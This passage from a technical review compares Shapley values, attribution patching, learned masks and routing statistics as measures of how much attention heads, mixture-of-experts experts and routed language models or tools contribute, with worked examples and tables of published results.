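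Measured by prediction error, each input has a unique part of 0, a redundant part of 0 and a synergistic part of 1/2. These numbers correctly identify pure synergy, but they do not show which inputs depend on each other. If four components formed two pairs, and each pair worked only when complete, every component would have the same three numbers however they were paired. Only the full list of pieces distinguishes the possible pairings. When an analyst has scored every coalition, the largest pieces are worth publishing next to the Shapley values.

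Aghilar and colleagues' theorem concerns the XOR function, and they say explicitly that it is not a universal impossibility result. In networks where most of the interaction is between pairs, a table of pairs would lose much less information.

### Estimating single removals from gradients

For thousands of components, even single removals can take too long. A common way to measure them is activation patching, the corrupted-prompt replacement described earlier. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements from one gradient calculation. If a replacement changes the activation by δ, and the score M has gradient ∇M and matrix of second derivatives H, then the estimate with its second-order correction is

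$$\Delta \approx \nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

The first term is ordinary attribution patching, which assumes the score changes linearly. The second allows for curvature and takes one more backward pass per component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested both, along with a version that splits the change into five smaller steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of all true effects.

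| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well when the curvature is moderate. In Pythia-410M, the replacement changed the activations so much that a single correction overshot and made the estimates worse. On factual recall in Llama, even five steps left errors of almost half the range, so no decision should rest on those estimates alone.

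Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. In Pythia-410M, 40% of all components had a ratio above 0.3. Flagging them caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only about a third of the flagged components had errors that large. On GPT-2, correcting only the components with a ratio above 0.1 achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation.

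The measured importance of head 4.11 depends heavily on the method. With the other heads still working, it had the seventh-largest true effect of any head in GPT-2 on the two-name task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect more than fourfold and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. When Aghilar and colleagues added it before any other head, it changed the score by only −0.02. The two studies used different replacement values and scores, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a head that needs others to be present would produce this contrast.

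Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use them to correct the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so they measured a small sample of components and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. A component's errors also tend to recur across prompts. For average effects on a factual task, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79%, though it can take up to a few thousand prompts for them to save as much computation as learning them required.

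All these methods estimate the effect of changing one component at a time, so even perfectly accurate estimates would share the main weakness of leave-one-out scores. Their sum can be very different from the effect of removing several components together. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that accurate single effects do not guarantee a circuit that works when its parts are tested together. The curvature matrix also contains terms for pairs of components, but Zhang and Wang note that the number of calculations needed to compute them all grows with the square of the number of components.

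Attribution patching is enough to narrow thousands of neurons or heads to a shortlist, provided the analyst then actually removes the leading candidates. It can easily miss backup heads, because they do almost nothing in the intact model. Repeating it with the top-ranked heads removed should reveal many of them, and the combined shortlist may then be small enough to score every coalition.

Some scores named after Shapley take little compute but don't measure performance. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) defines a coalition's value as the entropy of its heads' attention choices, a measure of how varied those choices are that can be calculated without removing any heads. The paper's formula for a head's score also adds half of the information the head shares with each other head in its layer, whereas the Shapley value of this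 game would subtract it. The score is still of some use for pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. For cuts below about 12%, random removal sometimes did better.

### Learning which components to keep

Learned masks do test components together, but they avoid scoring coalitions one by one. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each component an adjustable score and repeat three steps thousands of times:

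1. Pick a random number k, and turn the scores into a mask that keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components.
2. Run the model with the other components shifted towards their activations on a contrasting prompt.
3. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model stays closer to its original behaviour.

Because k changes at every step, one training run produces a ranking meant to work for circuits of every size. Earlier methods trained separate masks for different sizes, which took about 50 times as much compute in the comparison by Arora and colleagues.

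The method has the highest average score on a public benchmark for finding circuits, at 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked parts of the model, replaces the rest, and measures how much of the original logit difference remains, averaged over many circuit sizes. A partial network can exceed the full model's logit difference, so the score has no upper limit, and a score almost three times as high does not mean that the circuits are almost three times as accurate. Arora and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which gives higher scores to small circuits that still favor the right answer. On this measure, integrated gradients, a well-established gradient method, came close to their method and sometimes beat it.

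A learned mask is often better for finding a small group of components that can reproduce a behaviour. It requires a score that works with gradient descent, and it ranks components instead of giving them shares. In the example with A, B and C, B comes last in the best order for adding components, even though it solves as many tasks alone as A does, so the ranking wouldn't help someone find a replacement for A.

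## Experts in mixture-of-experts models: routing statistics against measured contribution

A mixture-of-experts model's router provides a record of which experts it picked for every token and how much weight each one got, which neurons and attention heads do not have. Engineers who want to shrink such a model often rank the experts by a statistic from this record instead of measuring each expert's contribution. They then delete the lowest-ranked experts and retrain briefly to recover lost performance. This works as intended only if the statistic identifies the experts that matter, which removal experiments can test.

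### The layer equation and its statistics

For a token with internal representation x, the output of a mixture-of-experts layer is

$$y=\sum_{i\in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where T is the set of k experts that the router selects, g_i is the routing weight of expert i, and E_i(x) is that expert's output. Four statistics commonly serve as measures of importance:

- **Use rate:** the share of tokens for which the expert runs.
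- **Mean routing weight:** the average of g_i over the tokens for which it runs.
- **Activation norm:** the average size of the expert's output.
- **Activation standard deviation:** how much its activations vary.

Routing statistics don't determine an expert's effect on the layer, let alone on the model. Suppose expert 1 has a weight of 0.73 and an output of length 1, while expert 2 has a weight of 0.27 and an output of length 5. Removing expert 1 without replacing it shifts the layer's output by 0.73, while removing expert 2 the same way shifts it by 1.35. Later layers may ignore, correct or amplify the shift, and may also send the token to different experts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* that expert layers usually influence later routing decisions more than attention layers do.

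Load balancing also pushes use rates towards equality during training, whatever the experts are worth. Use rates combine unrelated kinds of work, too. For each expert in GPT-OSS-20B, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would pick it, and grouped those features by meaning. The 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one group for an expert with a single coherent speciality and about 16.6 under random assignment. An expert can therefore be vital for one of its jobs and useless for another, while a single use rate covers both.

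### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had a similar argument in 2019 about attention weights. The models involved gave each word in a text a weight and based their prediction on the weighted average of the words' representations. Many papers presented the words with the largest weights as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested two things that should hold if attention weights explain a model's predictions. First, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, but their average rank correlation with leave-one-out scores for the words ranged from only 0.08 to 0.49 across the datasets. Second, different weights should give different predictions, but when Jain and Wallace moved the attention from "waste" to "was" in one negative film review, the prediction stayed the same. Shuffling the weights at random changed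 the output by a median of 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the second test because Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding another explanation does not refute it.

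They also tested a news dataset, where giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so there was almost nothing for attention to explain. They then trained complete models that made the same predictions with different attention weights, but these weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had. Finally, they used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.905, equal weights 0.863, and the alternative weights 0.700. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words were useful, although on one of the four datasets the alternative weights worked just as well.

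Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention's status as an explanation depends on whether an explanation must be faithful to what drives the prediction or merely plausible. An engineer deciding which expert to delete needs a faithful explanation, so the most relevant evidence is the weak correlation between attention weights and removal effects, which both sides accepted. In an experiment even closer to deleting an expert, *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) zeroed the largest attention weight and rescaled the rest, which left the model's decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), this debate helped move the field from visualising attention to removing heads and measuring the result.

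### Sixty tests of routing statistics

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Leonard Engmann and two colleagues ran the corresponding test for experts. They used three models, OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which run between 4 and 8 of about 60 experts for each token. They tested the four statistics at five layers of each model, which makes 60 combinations, or cells. For each cell they:

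1. sampled 200 token positions from Wikipedia text;
2. ranked the experts that ran at each position by the statistic;
3. zeroed the output of the highest-ranked expert and recorded the rise in loss, then did the same with only the lowest-ranked one removed;
4. tested whether the first rise was reliably larger than the second.

The effect size is the average difference between the two rises divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The table combines the 15 cells for each statistic. The last row is a control in which the experts are ranked by their routing weights at the token itself instead of by an average over the text.

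| Statistic | Cells with a positive effect | Average effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use rate | 10 of 15 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Mean routing weight | 8 of 15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Activation norm | 14 of 15 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Activation standard deviation | 12 of 15 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Routing weight at the token | 13 of 15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

These effects are small. If the differences followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.23 would mean that removing the higher-ranked expert did more damage at 59% of tokens, and an effect of 0.06 would mean 52%. None of the 60 cells passed both significance tests that Engmann and colleagues required, a t-test corrected for the number of comparisons and a rank-based test less sensitive to outliers.

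They report one exception among the controls, the weight at the token in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect of 0.231. This result passed the corrected t-test but failed the rank-based test, where its p-value of 0.019 was above the corrected threshold of 0.01. They had dismissed an almost identical effect of 0.222 in Qwen's last layer as noise because it failed the rank-based test. By the same rule, the OLMoE effect should also be dismissed as noise.

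The case against activation norm is also weaker than they suggest. They describe the signs as inconsistent for every statistic, but activation norm had a positive effect in 14 of 15 cells, which would happen about once in 2,000 attempts if each sign were an independent coin toss. The cells are not independent, however, because they share models and text. With 200 tokens per cell, a true effect of 0.2 would miss the corrected threshold more than half the time. The evidence supports the cautious version of their claim, that no statistic is reliable enough to pick the expert that matters at a given token, but it does not show that the statistics contain no information.

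The audit also suggests that routing weights measure how far an expert shifts its layer's output. In Qwen, the rank correlation between an expert's weight and the shift caused by removing it was 0.56 to 0.74. The layer equation partly guarantees this, because the size of the shift is the weight multiplied by the size of the expert's output. The shift had a much weaker correlation, at most 0.39, with the removal's effect on the model's final scores.

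The router's order looks more useful when its first choice is compared with all the others. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) reports that in seven of nine configurations, replacing the first-choice expert did more damage than replacing all the later choices together. Both exceptions were in OLMoE. In its last layer, replacing the seven later choices raised the loss by 0.085 more than replacing the first.

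### Why single removals cost so little

Engmann and colleagues also removed several experts at once from one layer of OLMoE, starting with those that had the highest weights. The table shows the average rise in loss over 500 tokens. Layer numbers start at zero, and layer 15 is the last.

| Experts removed, out of 8 | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
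| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 corresponds to a fall of about 8% in the probability of the correct token, so removing seven of the eight active experts has little effect in the early and middle layers. In the last layer, the same removal cut the probability by about 35%. Even there, the median token lost almost nothing, while the worst-affected 5% of tokens lost more than 90% of their probability. An average over ordinary text can hide the few tokens for which the experts are essential.

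Some tasks depend much more heavily on particular experts. In *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models on geographical facts with the top ten experts blocked. The score fell by 43% in Qwen and 76% in OLMoE. They attribute Qwen's smaller loss to its shared experts, which run for every token.

Engmann and colleagues infer from the redundancy that existing pruning methods succeed because almost any choice of experts would be harmless. This may be true of a single layer, but it doesn't hold for whole models, where small losses in many layers add up. In *SHAPE*'s tests, deleting a random 20% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its average benchmark score from 82.9 to 50.4, while deleting the least-used 20% lowered it to 72.2. Use rates also help identify experts that almost never run on a task, which are usually safe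 to delete for that task. The audit could not detect this benefit because it compared only experts that were active at the same token.

The audit measures leave-one-out scores. When experts can substitute for each other, these scores can be close to zero even if the experts' Shapley values are not. The audit therefore does not show how well routing statistics would predict Shapley values.

### Shapley values for Mixtral's 256 experts

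Dixit and colleagues estimated Shapley values for all the experts in Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight in each of 32 layers and runs two per layer for each token. They sampled 1,000 joining orders. This took just under nine days on one A100 GPU, which works out to about three seconds per coalition if they scored every one. The tasks were three kinds of arithmetic, recognising five languages, and naming capital cities.

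Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. In the first six layers, the same experts tended to matter for every task. In later layers, the shares were similar for tasks of the same kind, such as addition and subtraction, but differed greatly between arithmetic, languages and facts. Arithmetic relied mainly on the middle layers, which contributed very little to naming capitals.

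Dixit and colleagues tested the ranking by removing experts according to their shares for arithmetic, then having the model solve school mathematics word problems from GSM8K. The full model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest shares reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing a single top expert reduced it by about as much. Without the top 40, the model solved none of the questions. These results are good evidence for the top and bottom of the ranking, especially since the test problems differed from the sums used to calculate the shares. They are weaker evidence for the order in between, where sampling error is large compared with the differences between experts.

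Removing the lowest-ranked expert raised accuracy slightly. Dixit and colleagues suggest that the router had sometimes chosen this expert when it should not have. That is possible, but the slight rise could also be chance, and removing the five lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 4%.

They did not compare the shares with routing statistics, so the study does not show whether use rates would have identified the same important experts with a tiny fraction of the computation. The audit cannot answer this either, because the audited models run at most an eighth of their experts for each token, while Mixtral runs a quarter. Engmann and colleagues leave open whether routing statistics work better in models that run a larger fraction of their experts.

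### A game made of routing counts

*SHAPE* presents a much less expensive method that also takes its name from Shapley. It runs the unpruned model on 25 examples of a task and records which sets of k experts the router picks. The value v(A) of a set A is the number of tokens that went to exactly that set. The score of expert i is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}_i|}\sum_{A\in\mathcal{S}_i}\frac{1}{k}\left[v(A)-\alpha_i N_i(A)\right],\qquad \alpha_i=\min_{A\in\mathcal{S}_i}\frac{v(A)}{N_i(A)}$$

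Here 𝒮_i contains the recorded sets that include expert i, and N_i(A) is the number of different recorded sets that contain all the other members of A. The term α_i N_i(A) replaces the value of A without expert i, which the router's record does not include because the router always picks k experts.

Suppose a layer runs two experts per token, and the router sends 60 tokens to experts 1 and 2, 30 to experts 1 and 3, and 10 to experts 2 and 3. Every N_i(A) is 2. For expert 1, α is the smaller of 60/2 and 30/2, which is 15. The two brackets are 60 − 30 = 30 and 30 − 30 = 0. Halving them gives 15 and 0, and expert 1's score is their average, 7.5.

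| Expert | Tokens handled | Score from the formula | Score with α limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 7.5 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 70 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 5 | 9 |

Expert 2 scores higher than expert 1 only because its rarest pairing is rarer. An expert that always runs with the same partners scores zero, however often it runs. According to the method's description, α is at most 1, but the formula does not guarantee this. Imposing that limit gives the scores in the last column, where expert 1 again ranks first. Anyone using the method should therefore check which version the code calculates.

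Neither version is counterfactual. If someone replaced expert 2 with a network that always outputs zero, the router in that layer would still send it the same tokens for the same text. Expert 2's score would not change, although it would now contribute nothing. A measured v would reflect the replacement. *SHAPE* acknowledges that the formula does not aim to recover exact Shapley values and that routing counts are only a proxy for relevance to the task.

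Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, found a similar problem with attention weights, which they proved cannot be Shapley values if some tokens get more attention than others. The proof assumes that when a token is absent, the others receive its attention. A similar assumption changes the Shapley values computed from routing weights. Suppose a coalition's value is the sum of its experts' weights, which doesn't measure how well the model performs. If the weights stay fixed, two experts with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 have Shapley values of 0.73 and 0.27. If the router rescales the weights after each removal, every coalition except the empty one has a value of 1, so both experts get 0.5.

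Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found that attention flow does qualify as a Shapley value. It treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the greatest possible flow through the network. A token's flow is its Shapley value in a game whose score is the total flow, which they say reflects the model's confidence but not whether it is right. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) calls this kind of correspondence trivial, because the value of a coalition is simply the sum of its members' flows. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) rejects it because the greatest flow can often be achieved in several ways, whereas Shapley values are unique. Both criticisms are fair. Each way of achieving the flow defines a different game, and the flows are the Shapley values of that game only. Any list of numbers can be called Shapley values in this sense, so the name is informative only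 when the score v measures something that matters.

The routing-count score still does well at pruning. The table gives Qwen3-30B-A3B's average scores over seven benchmarks after pruning without retraining. The unpruned model scored 82.9. RAEP and EASY-EP are earlier methods that also account for the experts' outputs or the task.

| Rule for deleting experts | 20% deleted | 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|
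| Random | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| Lowest use rate | 72.2 | 57.3 |
| Lowest gating score | 73.4 | 59.3 |
| RAEP | 81.9 | 74.2 |
| EASY-EP | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| SHAPE | 82.4 | 81.3 |

SHAPE has a large advantage over the two simple routing statistics. Its smaller advantage over EASY-EP comes almost entirely from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The model's score on that benchmark rose from 58.6 to 67.7 when SHAPE deleted 40% of the experts, but fell to 53.1 when EASY-EP did. On the other six benchmarks, SHAPE averaged 83.6 and EASY-EP averaged 83.4. The paper also gives two different averages for GPT-OSS-20B with 40% of experts deleted, 79.0 and 77.5.

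Routing patterns on a task were therefore useful for choosing which experts to delete for that task. The results do not establish that the scores measure contribution, and they include no comparison with Shapley values from actual removals.

### Whether other experts would have done better

Removal experiments test the experts that the router chose, whereas Yoon and colleagues tested how good that choice was. They compared the router's selection, or route, with alternatives that use the same number of experts and therefore the same amount of computation. At each token they took the 32 experts with the highest router scores, added random noise to the scores, and kept the top k. They repeated this to get 32 alternative routes, recalculated the weights for each, and ran the rest of the model. They rated each route by the probability it gave to the actual next token, using text from solutions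 to mathematics problems that the model had already got right.

The tokens fall into three groups by the average probability from the alternative routes: confident (above 90%), ambiguous (between 50% and 90%), and fragile (at most 50%). The table shows the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
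| Router's route was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

The choice of route hardly matters on confident tokens, but on fragile ones some other route nearly always did better. The best route raised the probability by 20 percentage points on average. The gain was smaller in earlier layers, at 11 points in the first and 13 in the middle one. In the last layers of GPT-OSS-20B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, it was between 12 and 25 points. Ordinary training gives the router no information about the routes it did not take, which would explain why it does not choose the better ones.

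The gap is probably larger than the gain a better router could achieve. Yoon and colleagues chose the best of 32 alternatives after seeing the next token, which no router can do. They also warn that the actual token may sometimes have been a lucky guess. The router's own route is not particularly bad either. On fragile tokens, it was among the ten best of the 33 routes 36.7% of the time, slightly more than the 30.3% expected by chance. Because the alternatives are random variations on the router's choice, that choice may tend to rank near the middle.

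In a small experiment, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router to prefer sampled routes with a lower loss. Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B then solved slightly more competition mathematics problems for most numbers of attempts. The experts were unchanged, so at least some of the earlier errors were due to routing. But on the same text, the share of Qwen's fragile tokens for which the router chose the best route rose only from 0.6% to 1.9%, and the gap to the best route grew from 19.2 to 21.9 points.

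This method scores a route as a whole, so it can show that the router chose badly but not which expert caused the poor result. Shapley values could divide the score among the experts, but no published study seems to compare measured Shapley values with routing weights for the experts of a language model. The closest is *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026), which uses Shapley-based scores for routing. It gives an expert more weight when the input features that expert uses have larger SHAP values for the current example. The paper concludes that such scores are not automatically reliable for routing, and that the result depends heavily on how the method combines each expert's feature scores into one number. However, these SHAP values are assigned to input features rather than experts, and a feature can strongly influence an expert's prediction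 even when the prediction is wrong.

Comparing the experts' Shapley values directly with their routing weights would take little computation. One layer of Mixtral has eight experts and therefore 256 coalitions, only nine of which have fewer than the two experts the router needs. Scoring all 256 at three seconds each would take about 13 minutes, and a single run of the complete model on the same tasks would provide the routing weights.

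## Comparing Shapley values with a router's learned preference

Armstrong compared Shapley values with learned preference in systems whose components are whole language models. The routers in these systems keep their weights from one task to the next and adjust them after each success or failure. An analyst can therefore read a router's learned preference from its weights and compare it with Shapley values for the same components.

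### Multiplying weights down a tree

Armstrong's method is called BOHM, short for "byproduct of hierarchical metadata". It applies to routers arranged in a tree, such as a platform that chooses among providers, each of which chooses among its own models. A component's routing-state mass is the product of the weights on the path from the top of the tree to that component:

$$a_u=\prod_{e\in P(u)} w_e$$

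Here P(u) is the path to component u, and w_e is the routing weight at step e. The table shows a small tree with two providers, X and Y, each with two models.

| Model | Provider's weight | Model's weight within the provider | Routing-state mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| X2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Y1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Y2 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The masses of X1 and X2 add up to 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60, which is the weight of provider X. The same holds at every level of any tree, because the weights at each router add up to one. An analyst can report shares by provider or by model without recalculating them. Ordinary Shapley values lack this property, since merging A and B in the earlier example changed their combined share.

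The sums are exact even if the router has learned very little. Every task passes through the top router, but each router further down handles only some of the tasks, so its weights are learned from less evidence. Errors also multiply along the path. If three weights on a path are each 10% too high, the mass is about 33% too high.

Armstrong tested this on four mobile phone networks, each divided into regions, sites and cells, with 45,448 cells in total. In 167 comparisons between mass and a measure of network quality, the correlation was highest for sites in 101 cases, for regions in 65, and for cells in only one. But finer readings are not always worse. On a tree of US Census areas, the correlation was 0.72 for the 9 divisions, 0.53 for the 51 states and 0.69 for the 475 smallest areas.

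BOHM needs weights that persist between tasks. The router in a mixture-of-experts model calculates new weights for every token, so an analyst would have to accumulate them before applying BOHM.

### How the weights change

In Armstrong's experiments, each router picks an option at random in proportion to its weights. It then updates them with a step size η between zero and one:

- **After a success:** the chosen option's weight w becomes (1 − η)w + η, and every other weight shrinks by the factor 1 − η.
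- **After a failure:** the chosen option's weight shrinks by the factor 1 − η, and the other options divide what it lost in proportion to their current weights.

With two options at a preference of 0.5 each and η = 0.1, a success raises the chosen option's preference to 0.55. If the router then picks the same option and it fails, the preference drops to 0.495.

Only the top router needs to see whether a task succeeded. A lower router that handled the task can work out the result from whether its own weight rose or fell. In *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (2026), Armstrong proves that, with exact arithmetic, this method recovers the result at every depth.

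The same paper shows where the weights settle. Suppose two options fail at rates c₁ and c₂, and the first has weight w. The expected change in w after one task is

$$\eta\left[(1-w)\,c_2-w\,c_1\right]$$

The first option's weight w stops drifting at w = c₂/(c₁ + c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the two options' failure rates. For success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the failure rates are 0.2 and 0.4, so the weights settle at 2/3 and 1/3. The first option then handles twice as many tasks as the second and has half the failure rate, so both produce the same number of failures.

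Shapley values for the same two options depend on the game. If a coalition succeeds whenever any member does, and the options succeed independently, the values are 0.56 and 0.36, as calculated earlier. Dividing by their total gives shares of 0.61 and 0.39. These shares rank the options in the same order as the router's preferences but differ in size, and the difference can be much larger at other success rates.

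| Success rates | Routing weights | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| 98% and 96% | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.51 and 0.49 |
| 80% and 60% | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.61 and 0.39 |
| 10% and 5% | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

The routing weights depend on the ratio of the failure rates, which is two to one in each of the first two rows. The Shapley shares are closer to the ratio of the success rates. A router can therefore give a weight of 0.67 to an option that succeeds only slightly more often than the other.

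### What the router cannot observe

The router gives each task to only one option, so it gets no feedback on whether another would also have succeeded. Unlike Shapley values, its weights therefore don't account for overlap between the options.

With three options, this can reverse the ranking. Suppose the first two options solve the same 60% of problems, and the third solves the other 40%. In the any-solver game, the first two share the credit for their 60% and get Shapley values of 0.3 each, while the third gets 0.4. A router that cannot distinguish the two kinds of problem settles at weights of 3/7 for each of the first two and only 1/7 for the third, even though the third has the highest Shapley value.

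Those weights follow from Armstrong's formula for N options with failure rates c:

$$w_i=1-(N-1)\,\frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_N}$$

The formula applies only if it gives every option a positive weight. Otherwise, the router gradually drops the weakest options and divides the weight among the rest. The table shows an example and also includes an older rule, linear reward-penalty, which spreads the weight an option loses after a failure equally among the others. The Shapley shares again assume that the options succeed independently.

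| Success rate | Armstrong's rule | Linear reward-penalty | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The third option solves half of its tasks and accounts for a fifth of the Shapley value, yet Armstrong's rule gives it no routing-state mass. Under a third rule, which changes the weights only after successes, a router tends to converge on a single option. Routing-state mass depends on the update rule as well as on the components, so anyone who publishes it should state the rule.

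A router may also never return to an option it has dropped. In one of Armstrong's simulations, the best component, with a 97% success rate, moved to a branch that the router had already dropped. The overall success rate stayed at about 50% for the remaining 200,000 tasks. Keeping every weight above 1% solved the problem.

Even after a router has settled, its weights keep fluctuating because each result moves them. For the options with success rates of 0.8 and 0.6, a step size of 0.05 gives the first option's weight a long-run standard deviation of about 0.10. A single reading could easily be 0.57 or 0.77 instead of 0.67.

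### Eighteen models on a coding benchmark

Armstrong's largest comparison of language models used 18 models and 880 programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. The models' pass rates ranged from 6.8% to 80.0%. The tree had three tiers of six models, with each tier divided into three pairs. For each problem, the router picked one model, and its only feedback was whether that model passed. Armstrong ran the experiment 20 times with different random seeds.

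Armstrong used the any-solver game to calculate the Shapley values. The table compares each ranking with the ranking by pass rate. Kendall's rank correlation is the proportion of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the proportion that are in the opposite order. The 18 models form 153 pairs.

| Ranking | Correlation with pass rate | Pairs in the wrong order | Data needed |
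|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.980 | 1 or 2 | All 15,840 results (18 models on 880 problems) |
| Average of 20 routing states | 0.928 | 5 or 6 | 17,600 calls, covering 9,323 different results |
| One routing state, on average | 0.739 | 20 | 880 calls |

The high figure for Shapley values was almost guaranteed, because in this game a model's value is its pass rate with each solved problem weighted by one divided by the number of models that solved it. The 0.980 shows that giving more weight to problems few models solved hardly changed the order of these models. It does not show that Shapley values are the better measure, since the reference ranking was the pass rate itself, which anyone with all 15,840 results could calculate directly.

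The more informative result is that one routing state, learned from a single result per problem, ordered about 87% of the pairs correctly. Averaging 20 states did better but took more calls than running every model on every problem, so it saves computation only if the system would have handled those calls anyway. A deployed system usually has one routing state, so 0.739 is the more realistic figure.

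The tree itself helped, because Armstrong had sorted the models into tiers by LiveCodeBench pass rate. With random tiers, the correlation for one routing state fell from 0.739 to 0.507. Tiers based on MMLU, a general knowledge test, worked as well as the original tiers on the models that had MMLU scores. But when Armstrong used the LiveCodeBench tiers for HumanEval, another coding benchmark, the correlation was only 0.105. Sorting the models by HumanEval score raised it to 0.476.

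The Shapley values in this game depend only on which models solve which problems, so grouping the models doesn't affect them. If a model's mass and Shapley value differ, the cause may be how the tree groups the models.

### Five drivers and five tools

The tool study measured coalitions directly. Armstrong ran each of the five drivers on the seven benchmarks with all 31 non-empty menus of the five tools. On each problem, the driver saw only the tools on the menu and chose one, and Armstrong graded the answer. With 100 problems for each of the 35 pairings of driver and benchmark, the study produced 108,500 graded answers.

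Armstrong then compared the ranking of the tools by Shapley value with their ranking by routing-state mass. Kendall's correlation ranged from −0.80 to +1.00.

| Pairings | Number | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's favourite tool was the best one | 9 | +0.22 |
| Another tool was better | 26 | +0.01 |
| All pairings | 35 | +0.06 |

A driver's preference was therefore almost useless for predicting the Shapley ranking in most pairings, and only slightly useful when the driver had found the best tool. Armstrong checked whether drivers simply favoured tools from their own model family. In the 26 pairings where the driver and its favourite came from different families, the difference between the two averages was 0.34 instead of 0.21.

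Other researchers have also found routers and drivers that strongly favour certain options. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that trained routers pick the model with the best overall record far more often than the distribution of correct answers across models justifies. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes routers that overuse the most expensive model as the budget grows. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that language models can be biased when choosing among equivalent tools.

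The table shows two pairings on LiveCodeBench. GLM-5.1 sent 69% of the problems to DeepSeek-V3.2, although gpt-oss-120b did better on the same 100 problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used gpt-oss-120b most often, for 45% of the problems.

| Tool | Mass, GLM-5.1 | Shapley value, GLM-5.1 | Mass, Qwen3.6 | Shapley value, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.30 | +0.29 | 0.42 | +0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | +0.26 | 0.18 | +0.23 |
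| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.04 | +0.19 | 0.12 | +0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | −0.07 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.15 | −0.11 | 0.15 | −0.03 |

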